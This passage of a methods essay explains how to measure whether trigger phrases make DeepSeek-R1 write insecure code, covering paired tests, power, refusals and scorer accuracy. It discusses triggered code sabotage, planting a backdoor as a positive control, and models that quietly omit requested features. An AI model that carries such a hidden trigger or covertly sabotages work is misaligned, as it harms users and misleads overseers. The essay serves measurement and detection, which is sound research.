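The between-task part of the calculation, *ω*², is needed only when a claim extends beyond the tasks tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If CrowdStrike claims only that mentioning Tibet makes DeepSeek-R1's code worse on the 50 tasks CrowdStrike used, *ω*² drops out and the error bars shrink. If the claim is about DeepSeek-R1's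 code in general, the calculation has to include *ω*². According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population. Keller and colleagues favor mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the performance of each system. In a trigger experiment, such a regression could also estimate how much the effect varies between tasks.

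Rewording a task does not make it a new one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each question in six wordings but counted each question as one independent unit.

Miller advises against removing within-task variation by setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero, because this changes the model's behavior and can turn variation within tasks into variation between them. The problem is worse with a poor baseline. If a model writes vulnerable code 85% of the time on every task, it may well do so every time at temperature zero, leaving no room for the trigger to have an effect.

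### Testing the pairs

With one response per task in each arm, McNemar's test is the natural choice. Let *b* be the number of tasks where the response is secure without the trigger and vulnerable with it, and *c* the number where the reverse happens. The difference between the arms is (*b* − *c*)/*T*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*T* if the trigger has no effect. The test uses only the tasks where the verdict changes. If the trigger has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, so *b* is distributed like the number of heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses.

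In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test to check whether compressing a model harms it. On about 25,000 questions, they detected a 0.79-point drop in accuracy, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect) of about 0.00002. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically make the error bars about 2.2 times too wide, assuming that verdicts change on about 10% of questions. Verdicts change more often when a model samples its answers at a normal temperature, so pairing would help a trigger experiment less.

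Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, show that the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is at most about 2.8 × √(*ρ*/*T*), where *T* is the number of tasks and *ρ* is the share of tasks whose verdict changes. With 500 tasks and changes on 10% of them, this bound is 4.0 points. They suggest that evaluators state this figure before running the experiment. In the invented example, *ρ* would be about 13%, and detecting a shift from 85% to 86.5% would take about 4,300 pairs instead of 8,300 responses per arm.

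Evaluators should not count repeats as separate tasks in McNemar's test. If the trigger makes four tasks worse and one better, the one-sided p-value is 0.19, which is weak evidence of harm. If the evaluator then runs every task five times and gets identical results, pooling the runs gives 20 changes for the worse and five for the better. The p-value drops to 0.002, even though the repeats added no information about other tasks. Kübler and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the repeats for each task. They then flip the sign of each task's difference at random, thousands of times, and count how often the resulting total is at least as large as the real one.

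### Choosing tasks that can get worse

An average baseline of 85% across 20 tasks could mean that every task produces vulnerable code 85% of the time, or that 17 tasks always do and three never do. In the second case, only the three secure tasks can get worse on a yes/no score. Even if the trigger made all three produce vulnerable code, the one-sided p-value would be 0.125. Kroiz and Singh published their responses, so anyone could check which case is closer to the truth.

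Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to change. They ran a small Llama model ten times on 12,032 questions, and it got the same verdict every time on 5,604 of them. When they later compressed the model, 86% to 89% of the changes were in the remaining questions, which made up a little over half of the total.

This rule needs some adjustment for triggers because it removes tasks the model always gets right as well as those it always gets wrong. Compression adds a little noise everywhere and mostly affects borderline questions, but a trigger might spoil programs the model normally writes well. The best tasks for detecting a change therefore depend on its type, as shown by the number of responses per arm needed for 80% power.

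| Baseline vulnerability rate | If the odds ratio is always 1.59 | If the trigger always spoils one secure program in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,250 | 150 |
| 19% | 410 | 410 |
| 50% | 290 | 1,500 |
| 85% | 680 | 8,300 |

If the trigger makes the model slightly less careful, tasks with a baseline near 50% are best. If it makes otherwise secure programs insecure, tasks the model almost always gets right are best by a wide margin. An evaluator who doesn't know which to expect should include both kinds and drop the tasks the model always fails.

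The evaluator has to select the tasks using separate pilot runs, or the selection will create a false effect. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code 85% of the time on every task. The evaluator collects five responses per task without the trigger and keeps the tasks where at least two were secure. About one task in six will qualify by chance, and only 56% of the responses collected for those tasks will be vulnerable. If the evaluator reuses these responses as the control arm and collects new ones with the trigger, about 85% of the new ones will be vulnerable, even if the trigger has no effect. The trigger will then appear to have raised the rate of vulnerable code by about 29 points.

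Collecting fresh responses for both arms solves this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice about adjusting prompts and settings, and calls using the same data for tuning and final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Kaplan, for example, did a preliminary run on seven kinds of misaligned behavior, picked two that showed clear shifts, and wrote new questions for both. With the new questions, the estimated shift for one of them, self-interest, shrank from about 18 points to 12.

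### Scoring severity instead of yes or no

A yes/no score misses a change from a minor flaw to a critical one. Tasks that the model always fails can provide information again if the scorer records how badly it fails them.

Changing how an experiment uses severity scores can greatly reduce the number of responses it needs. Suppose that without the trigger, 5% of programs score 1 on the five-point severity scale, 10% score 2, 25% score 3, 35% score 4 and 25% score 5, and that the trigger multiplies the odds of scoring at or above each cut-off by 1.59. Counting scores of 3 or more as vulnerable gives a baseline of 85%, and the experiment needs about 680 responses per arm. Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers the baseline to 60% and the requirement to about 320 per arm. Comparing average scores takes about 250 per arm. Most of the reduction therefore comes from choosing a cut-off with a less extreme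 baseline, which requires no new scoring if the severity scores already exist.

Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with a small decline, where using the full scores gave p-values 2 to 10 times smaller than reducing each comparison to a win or a loss. The full scores also worked better in tests on a real model's answers.

An average grade counts a step from 1 to 2 the same as a step from 4 to 5, although the latter may matter far more to the owner of the software. It also depends on the scorer's ability to tell neighboring grades apart, which is harder than detecting a flaw. The evaluator has to choose between an average and a particular cut-off before seeing the comparison, because trying each option and reporting the best result produces false positives.

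### When finding nothing means something

Drug trials have a similar problem with null results. If a new painkiller and an old one perform equally well in a trial, both may have relieved pain, or the patients may have had too little pain for either drug to relieve. ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups in clinical trials, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Without it, a finding of no difference is little evidence about the drugs. One remedy is to add a placebo group. If the old painkiller beats the placebo, the trial could detect pain relief.

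A trigger experiment can fail in the same way if it has too few responses, tasks that always fail, a scorer that misses the relevant flaws, or a copy of the model that lacks the behavior. A power calculation accounts for only the first two problems, and only if its assumptions hold.

A **positive control** tests the whole experiment by planting an effect of known size and checking that the experiment detects it. For example, the evaluator could train a copy of the model to write insecure code when the prompt mentions a lighthouse museum and secure code otherwise, then run it through the same tasks, scorer and analysis as the real triggers. The planted effect should be about as large as the one in question, because detecting a 60-point difference doesn't show that the experiment can detect an 8-point one. CrowdStrike reports that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed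 much the same biases, often in more extreme form. That version would be cheaper to train and would also be sensible to use for another replication attempt.

Kaplan has done this for misaligned behavior, though without a trigger. Kaplan trained copies of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the copy trained only on correct answers was the baseline. Kaplan then measured how often each copy declined offers of more resources or power than its task needed.

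A null result in one setting does not rule out a large effect in another. With reasoning switched on, the baseline copy gave the aligned answer about 97% of the time, and the test could detect shifts of about 3 points. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers shifted by 1.2 points, too little to detect. With reasoning switched off, the test could detect only shifts of roughly 8 points or more, but the same copy's aligned answers fell by 30 points. Running only the more precise test would have led to the wrong conclusion about what the training had done. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, so a trigger could conceivably have an effect that appears only when an operator cuts the reasoning short, though nobody seems to have tested this.

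Some positive controls take less work. One is a prompt with a known effect, such as the one-sentence security reminder that Wu and colleagues used. The reminder barely affected one of their four models, so it needs a pilot run. Another is to replace 8 in every 100 saved responses from one arm with vulnerable versions of the same programs, then check whether the scorer and the analysis recover the difference. This would expose a scorer that is too crude, but it doesn't test whether the model responds to triggers.

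A planted effect may differ in size from one setup to another. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) tested two methods of speeding up a model that had previously lowered its quality scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. The new experiment detected both losses, but they were about twice as large, partly because it included harder problems.

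**Null runs** check whether an experiment finds effects where none exist. The evaluator runs the plain prompt twice, treats the results as two arms, and compares them. In the study of harmful medical training, Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 model configurations. On the questions about self-interest, two of the 40 comparisons were significant, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The unmodified model's score also varied by up to 3 points between server instances, so evaluators should run the arms of a trigger experiment side by side on the same system.

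**Placebo triggers** are phrases that resemble the real trigger but should have no effect. For "based in Tibet", they might be "based in Portugal" or "based in Ohio". They are needed because comparing the trigger with the plain prompt alone is a poor test. Any added phrase could change the output slightly, and a large enough sample would make even a trivial change statistically significant. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, harmless changes to the layout of multiple-choice questions moved scores by 2 to 10 points. This is weak evidence, since they used only 50 questions per layout and each question was worth 2 points.

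With placebos, the evaluator can test whether the real trigger stands out from similar phrases. If harmless place names differ from one another by 3 points beyond sampling error, a 4-point effect of "Tibet" is unremarkable no matter how many responses support it. A simple test ranks the phrases by vulnerability rate. If nothing distinguishes the real trigger from 19 placebos, it has a 5% chance of ranking worst. Four placebos are too few, because the real trigger would rank worst by chance 20% of the time.

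An **equivalence test** checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. An ordinary test checks only whether they rule out zero, and because a small experiment can easily fail to do so, that failure does not establish equivalence. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, such as 3 points in either direction, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. In the study of faster inference, Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the run, and could then report that a 4-bit version of the model was equivalent to the original while a 3-bit version was not.

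The replication would not pass such a test. With 100 independent responses per arm and 85% vulnerable code in both, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends 8.3 points either side of zero. Even a measured difference of zero would therefore not rule out an increase of 8.2 points, the size of the original shift. If the trigger had no effect, the experiment would need about 870 responses per arm for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 5 points, and about 2,400 per arm for equivalence within 3 points.

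A margin also has to suit the baseline. At a baseline of 85%, a three-point margin would allow a trigger to eliminate a fifth of the secure code. A trigger that spoils one secure program in ten would raise the rate of insecure code by only 1.5 points, well inside the margin. To rule that out, the evaluator would need either a margin below 1.5 points and more than 9,700 responses per arm, or tasks on which the model writes secure code more often.

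## How to count refusals and programs that do not run

The sample sizes above count programs that an evaluator can score, but a request doesn't always produce one. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong in the CrowdStrike experiment, and sometimes wrote invalid code. Many evaluators drop such responses and compare the rest, which can make a trigger look harmful even when it doesn't change how the model writes code.

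In this invented example, both arms contain the same 100 tasks. Sixty are simple, such as formatting a newsletter, and 40 are difficult, such as storing passwords. With the trigger, the model refuses most of the simple tasks, perhaps because a newsletter for a banned group is more obviously political than a password function.

| | Simple tasks | Difficult tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable without the trigger | 3 of 60 (5%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |
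| Refused with the trigger | 40 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 45 of 100 |
| Vulnerable among answers with the trigger | 1 of 20 (5%) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |

The model writes vulnerable code exactly as often as before on each kind of task. The overall rate still rises by 8 points, about as much as in the published result for Tibet, because most of the remaining answers are to difficult tasks.

Real refusals also vary by task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, reports that Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time when an open-ended prompt asked it to judge whether a text was offensive. Refusals were less of a problem on a logical inference task.

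Giving both arms the same tasks balances them, but the model refuses only after it has read the trigger. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of how rewording a request affects model judges, points out that refusal is therefore an outcome of the rewording. Analyzing only the answered items therefore undoes the balance.

Filtering out refusals can distort a model's error rate more when there are more of them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) filtered them out on most of its tests. On 14,000 medical questions, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times and the warm version 50 times. Counting all 633 refusals as wrong answers would raise the original model's error rate by less than 5 points. If it had refused 45% of the questions, the distortion could have been ten times as large.

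### Truncation by death

Clinical researchers call this problem truncation by death. If a trial measures how well patients breathe after a month, patients who have died have no measurement, and a treatment that saves very sick patients can make the survivors look worse on average. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes a trial that compared smaller ventilator breaths with the traditional setting in patients with severe lung injury. With smaller breaths, 75% of patients survived, compared with 65% on the traditional setting. But 17% of the survivors in the smaller-breath group could breathe unaided by day 28, compared with 21% in the traditional group. Part of that gap may come from very sick patients whom the smaller breaths kept alive.

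Evaluators should log timeouts and refusals separately. If a server times out, the evaluator can send the request again. If the model refuses, that run has no program, and resending the request until the model complies would limit the experiment to comparing answers. The same distinction applies in clinical trials, where a patient who moves away still has a lung function that nobody measured, but a patient who dies has none. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, stress that the dead patient's outcome is not missing, because there is no hidden value to recover.

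### Five rules for different questions

Drug trials deal with this by fixing the exact question in advance. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline known as ICH E9(R1), defines an estimand as a precise description of the effect that a trial sets out to estimate. The description has to cover intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A refusal leaves no code to measure. A static analyzer can often still read a program that doesn't run, but the measurement's meaning changes because a flaw in a program that nobody can use may not matter.

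The guideline gives five strategies for handling intercurrent events. *tteICE* (2026), a software package for analyzing clinical trials, pairs each with the question it answers, and the table below does the same for generated code.

| Strategy | Rule for generated code | Question | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Score the code the user ends up with, ignoring any refusals or errors along the way | How does the trigger affect the code that people end up using? | An auditor of finished software |
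| Composite variable | Count a refusal or a broken program as a failure | How often does a request produce a working, secure program? | A user who needs the program |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what the model would have written if it had not refused | How secure would the code be without refusals? | A researcher into the model's dispositions |
| While on treatment | Score only the code from before the model stopped | How secure is the work up to that point? | An auditor of an agent that saves its work as it goes |
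| Principal stratum | Compare only requests that would yield a working program both with and without the trigger | Does the trigger make the code itself worse? | A researcher into the model's dispositions |

The treatment policy strategy does not work for death, as ICH notes, or for a final refusal. It can work for refusals if the experiment includes a simulated user who then rephrases the request, although some of these users will still get nothing.

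A composite can also treat refusals as harmless. A refusal fails the user who asked for a program, but it brings no insecure code into the company, which may be all a security auditor cares about. The study of warm models similarly counted refusals as correct answers on its disinformation test.

The hypothetical strategy needs a detailed scenario. An evaluator could start the model's answer with a line of code for it to continue, retrain it not to refuse, or score the code snippets that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes in its reasoning before it declines. These methods could easily give different results, because retraining changes the model and the snippets are only drafts. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) objects to scenarios that can never occur, such as patients continuing a drug despite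 serious side effects. That objection is weaker for language models, because anyone with the weights can create the scenario and observe the result.

Their criticism of the while-on-treatment strategy applies better here. They argue that the strategy specifies which data to use without defining an effect. If a trigger makes an agent stop after 20 lines instead of 200, the code will probably contain fewer flaws just because it is shorter.

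Hernán and colleagues also consider principal strata irrelevant to practical decisions, because nobody can identify the patients in them. This is a good reason for a user or an auditor to choose a different strategy. For a researcher, though, the effect within the principal stratum most closely matches the claim that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when certain words appear.

### One set of responses, four results

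Suppose that without the trigger, a model never refuses and 19% of its programs are vulnerable. With the trigger, it refuses 45% of requests, and 27% of the programs it writes are vulnerable. These numbers combine CrowdStrike's baseline with its refusal rate for Falun Gong and its approximate vulnerability rate for Tibet, because CrowdStrike has not published both rates for either trigger. For simplicity, we assume that every program runs.

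| What the evaluator reports | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable share of answers | 19% | 27% | +8 points |
| Vulnerable programs as a share of requests | 19% | 15% | −4 points |
| Requests that do not produce a secure program | 19% | 60% | +41 points |
| Vulnerable share among requests the model would answer either way | 0% to 34.5% | 27% | −7.5 to +27 points |

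An evaluator can get the 4-point fall by accident. A static analyzer finds nothing to flag in a refusal, so a pipeline that doesn't check for refusals would record them as secure programs. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, using tools that score text for bias. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests that mentioned North Koreans but only 20 of 60 that mentioned Americans. Two other models refused none. When only the answers were scored, a word-list tool gave the texts about North Koreans 2.16 times the bias score of those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less badly treated.

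Filling in the missing results has a similar problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, excludes refusals but also repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common response to the same item. This check is reasonable when few responses are missing. But if most answers to every coding task are secure, it would count all 45 refusals as secure programs and give the same 4-point fall.

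### Bounds on the effect on the code itself

The last row of the table gives a range because the data don't show which requests led to the vulnerable programs. The model answers all 100 requests without the trigger and 55 with it, so it would answer those 55 either way. With the trigger, 27% of the programs for those 55 requests are vulnerable. Without it, 19 programs across all 100 requests are vulnerable, but it is unknown how many of them came from the same 55.

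All 19 might belong to this group, which would make its baseline 19/55, or 34.5%. It is also possible that none do, because the 45 refused requests could account for all 19. The effect of the trigger is therefore between 27 − 34.5 = −7.5 points and 27 − 0 = +27 points. Zhang and Rubin introduced bounds of this kind. These bounds would be just as wide with unlimited responses, and sampling error widens the range further. With 250 independent responses per arm, the method in *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a 95% confidence interval of about −18 to +33 points.

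Rare refusals create much less uncertainty about the effect. If the model refused only 5% of requests with the trigger, the effect would lie between +7 and +12 points.

The largest published shift is much less certain. For the Islamic State, the flawed share rose from 22.8% to 42.1%, but the model refused 61% of requests. If the 42.1% leaves out refusals, and the model refused none of the requests behind the 22.8% figure, the effect on the code could be between −16 and +42 points. The entire shift could therefore come from a change in which requests the model answered.

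These calculations rely on monotonicity, the assumption that the trigger never makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. This holds whenever the model refuses nothing without the trigger. The equivalent assumption is much less plausible for programs that don't run, because some bugs appear by chance in either arm. Suppose that 80% of programs run without the trigger and 70% with it, and that three quarters of the running programs in each arm are vulnerable. With monotonicity, the effect is between −11 and +4 points. Without it, as few as half of the requests might yield a running program in both arms, and the effect could be between −35 and +40 points.

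### Narrowing the bounds

In *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, Yang and Ding (2018) concede that many such bounds are too wide to be useful, and they narrow them using data on how long patients survived. For code, the most useful extra information is probably which task the program was written for.

In the example with simple and difficult tasks, an evaluator can calculate the bounds for each kind separately. Without the trigger, 16 of the 40 programs for difficult tasks were vulnerable. With the trigger, the model refused five difficult tasks, so at least 11 of those 16 programs belong to tasks it answered both times. The simple tasks add between zero and three vulnerable programs. The baseline for the 55 answered requests is therefore between 20% and 34.5%, which puts the effect between −7 and +7 points. Without the split by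 difficulty, the upper limit would be +27.

Repeated runs let the evaluator treat each task as its own group, which medical trials can't do with patients because no one can go through the same month many times under both treatments. If the model always refuses some tasks with the trigger and never refuses the others, the evaluator can remove the refused tasks from both arms and compare the rest directly. The bounds also shrink to a single value if each task consistently yields either vulnerable or secure code without the trigger. But if every task has the same 45% chance of a refusal and the same 19% chance of vulnerable code, repeated runs don't narrow the bounds at all. Five runs per prompt, as in the CrowdStrike experiment, are probably too few for this method, because tasks will by chance look more consistent than they are and the calculated bounds will be too narrow.

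The evaluator can get a single estimate by also assuming that, for any given task, whether the model refuses is unrelated to how securely it would have written the code. The evaluator then weights each task's baseline result by how often the model answers that task with the trigger. In the example, simple tasks get a weight of 1/3 and difficult tasks get 7/8. The weighted baseline is 27%, which correctly gives an effect of zero.

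*A First Course in Causal Inference* calls this the principal score method and warns that its assumption cannot be tested from the data. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still allows a partial check, because the assumption becomes more believable if the plans for refused requests look as careful as the plans for answered ones.

### Reporting each outcome

An evaluator can serve all of these readers by reporting the share of requests in each arm that led to each of four outcomes: a refusal, a program that doesn't work, a program that works but is vulnerable, and a program that works and is secure. Readers can then use these shares to calculate the quantity they care about. Publishing the counts for each task would also let them calculate narrower bounds. For bias, Kashif and colleagues similarly recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the bias in completed answers.

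The evaluator needs to define the groups carefully, because small details can change the result. Kashif and colleagues found that, in their second set of prompts, Llama refused requests about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as those about Americans. Their original search for phrases such as "I can't" would have put the ratio at 1.15, because it missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe.

They also suggest a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. A coding experiment might need one for programs that leave out a requested feature, such as a login check, because a model that objects to a customer could do part of the job without openly refusing.

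"Doesn't work" is just as ambiguous. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) ran syntax checkers on code from real ChatGPT conversations. A syntax check would have caught the invalid PHP in CrowdStrike's example, but a Python program that calls a nonexistent method can pass the check and crash when it runs. Only running a program against tests of what it should do can show whether it works.

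The share of requests that produce a working, secure program is a good choice for the main result because it includes every request. This keeps the arms balanced and prevents a model from improving its score by refusing difficult tasks. ICH similarly argues for including deaths in a trial's outcome, so that the result reflects any lives the treatment saves.

The main objection to a combined rate is that it hides which part changed. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems*, accept that a composite outcome has a well-defined effect, but note that it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on everything else. In the example with 45% refusals, 40% of requests produce a secure program. A model that never refuses and writes vulnerable code 60% of the time would have the same score but be more dangerous, because its users would receive vulnerable programs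 that they might trust.

Changes in the share of programs that work and the share of those that are secure can also cancel out. Suppose that without a trigger, 80% of programs work and 75% of those are secure, while with the trigger every program works but only 60% are secure. Either way, 60% of requests produce a program that is both working and secure. An evaluator who tested only this combined rate would report no effect, even though the share of requests that produce a working but vulnerable program doubled from 20% to 40%.

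## How well analyzers and model judges recognize insecure code

After setting aside refusals and programs that don't run, an evaluator needs a scorer to sort the rest into vulnerable and secure. Researchers have tested the common scorers against human reviewers, security tests and working exploits. In these tests, Youden's J, the fraction of a true difference that appears in the scores, ranges from slightly below zero to about 0.9. The values for CodeQL alone span nearly that whole range.

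### Analyzers against human reviewers

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared human labels for 1,080 Python programs with the results of CodeQL and Semgrep, which matches code against a library of patterns. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its own drafts. Each task targets one weakness, and trained reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs.

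The study reports each tool's recall (sensitivity) and precision, which let us calculate specificity. About 421 programs were vulnerable and 659 were secure. CodeQL's recall was 0.34, so it caught about 143 of the vulnerable ones. Its precision was 0.67, so it flagged about 214 programs in total, 71 of them secure. That leaves 588 of the 659 secure programs unflagged, a specificity of 0.89.

| Rule for calling a program vulnerable | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
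|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Semgrep flags it | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Both flag it | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| At least one flags it | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Semgrep catches more flaws than CodeQL but also raises more false alarms, and by this measure the two tools are equally good. Combining them hardly helps, because Semgrep already flags nearly all the vulnerable programs that CodeQL catches.

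Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs, almost exactly the share that the reviewers found vulnerable, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed about 194 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 secure ones, so comparing only the totals would overstate its accuracy. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 35% of its individual verdicts were wrong, while their recall and precision figures imply 37%. The totals would also no longer match at a worse baseline. If 80% of the programs had been vulnerable, a tool with the same error rates would have flagged only 50%.

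Some of the false alarms may be real flaws, because the reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task targets. The misses are more clearly errors. For example, neither tool flagged a program with a pattern that was supposed to restrict redirects to example.com. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` might get past the pattern, and browsers would go to evil.com because they treat example.com as a username.

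Analyzers can also lose track of dangerous data. *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that loads a visitor's login token with Python's pickle format, which lets an attacker run code on the server. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the function, but CodeQL missed it because it stopped following the token when the code entered an error-handling block.

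CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which used 41 queries, 12 of them written for particular test scenarios. Its results matched manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. The published figures are consistent with 19 correct flags, one false alarm and two misses, which would give a J of 0.85.

However, the researchers inspected equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs, which can make sensitivity look too high. Suppose that CodeQL flags only a fifth of all programs and that, as in this sample, two in 20 unflagged programs are vulnerable. Out of 1,000 programs, it would catch 190 vulnerable ones and miss 80, so its sensitivity would be 70% instead of the published 90.5%. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) audited only flagged code, so it could not detect vulnerabilities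 that the analyzers missed. An expert confirmed 82% of CodeQL's flags and 74% of Semgrep's.

### The detector in CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval, the benchmark that Kroiz and Singh used for their static-analysis run, has its own detector with 189 rules. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) hand-labeled 50 model-written programs or fragments per language and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. If it flagged 30% of that sample, as it did on average across the benchmark, its specificity was about 0.98 and its J about 0.77.

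Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. They ran the detector on 800 programs from CyberNative, a public dataset that gives a secure and a vulnerable answer to each coding question. Sensitivity was 0.70, not far below the original figure, but specificity was only 0.52, so J was 0.22. On 142 model-written Python programs that they labeled themselves, J was 0.23.

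The choice of programs probably explains much of this difference. Bhatt and colleagues created the benchmark's tasks by running the detector on open-source code and asking models to write code similar to what it flagged, so the tasks involve patterns that the detector's rules cover. The rules also target insecure practices, which are not always vulnerabilities. Copying text with `strcpy` in C, for example, is a risky practice even if the text always fits in the destination buffer. In CyberNative, the secure answer solves the same problem as the vulnerable one, so it may well contain similar code that triggers the same rule.

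If the replication used this detector as its static analyzer, a true increase of 8.2 points would have appeared as about 6 points with the original accuracy, but as less than 2 points with the accuracy Xu and colleagues measured.

### Analyzers against tests and exploits

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, checked Semgrep and Bandit against three other reference standards. BaxBench attacks web applications with exploits, SecEvalPlus runs security tests on 140 short tasks, and a model judge scored programs for the RiskyPy benchmark. The table shows results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages, and each benchmark's counts pool three runs of the same tasks.

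| Benchmark and reference standard | Flagged among insecure programs | Flagged among secure programs | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench (exploits) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 35 of 98 (36%) | −0.03 |
| SecEvalPlus (security tests) | 9 of 215 (4%) | 3 of 132 (2%) | 0.02 |
| RiskyPy (model judge) | 90 of 96 (94%) | 99 of 115 (86%) | 0.08 |

A J near zero means that the tools flag secure and insecure programs about equally often, so the share of programs flagged barely depends on how many are insecure. On BaxBench, these rates imply that the analyzers would flag 36% of the applications if none were exploitable and 32% if all were, so a trigger could make every application exploitable without increasing the number flagged.

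The cause differs between the benchmarks. In BaxBench, the most common alert warns that a server accepts connections from any address, but the task requires this so that the tests can reach the server. The warning is accurate but unrelated to whether the exploits work. Some applications that survived the exploits may also have flaws that nobody attacked. In SecEvalPlus, many of the weaknesses have no telltale pattern in the code, so the analyzers almost never raise an alert.

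*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write its tasks and kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged the program that GPT-4o-mini wrote for it. This selection gives the tools a sensitivity of 94%, but they also flag nearly all the secure programs.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for flaws that analyzers miss. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and 654 files produced no alert. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of these. An agent based on the same model then wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. It confirmed a weakness in 83 files and found partial evidence in another 12, so at least 95 of the 654 files without alerts (14.5%) showed signs of being exploitable.

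This result gives only an upper limit on the tools' sensitivity, because nobody attacked the 701 flagged files. If all 95 findings are real and every flagged file was also vulnerable, the tools caught at most 701 of 796 vulnerable files, or 88%. The true figure is probably much lower, since some flagged files must be secure and the agent never attacked the 419 clean files in which the model suspected nothing.

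The 95 findings are weaker evidence than human-checked exploits, because one model both proposed the flaws and confirmed them. For instance, it confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers, but a demonstration of that flaw may only need to show that the program uses an ordinary generator instead of a secure one. Most of the confirmed flaws also came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, a set of handwritten coding tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws.

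### Model judges

CrowdStrike's judge had 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 on the 85 random responses that one person also scored. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, calculated from true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The judge's accuracy of 91% and F1 of 0.89 narrow down its counts. It must have made 8 errors in 85 responses, since 7 would round to 92% accuracy and 9 to 89%. With 8 errors, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + 8), where TP is the number of vulnerable responses the judge correctly flagged. This rounds to 0.89 only if TP is between 31 and 34, so the judge correctly passed between 43 and 46 secure responses.

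The published figures don't separate the 8 errors into misses and false alarms. If all were misses, the judge never flagged a secure response and its sensitivity was about 80%. If all were false alarms, it caught every vulnerable response but flagged 15% or 16% of the secure ones. Either way, J is between 0.79 and 0.85, far higher than for most of the analyzers. But the split matters for the baseline, because with a false-alarm rate of 15%, most of the 19% of responses that the judge called vulnerable without a trigger could have been secure.

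The check also covered only 85 responses, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 83% to 95%. The responses were sampled from 121 versions of the system prompt, an average of less than one per version, so they can't show whether the judge was as accurate on code for Tibet as on code for an unnamed customer. The person scored the code with the same framework as the judge, so their agreement partly measures how consistently they applied it. If the framework omits some kind of flaw, both would miss it.

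Other model judges have done much worse. Xu and colleagues tested four on the 800 CyberNative programs, half of which are vulnerable.

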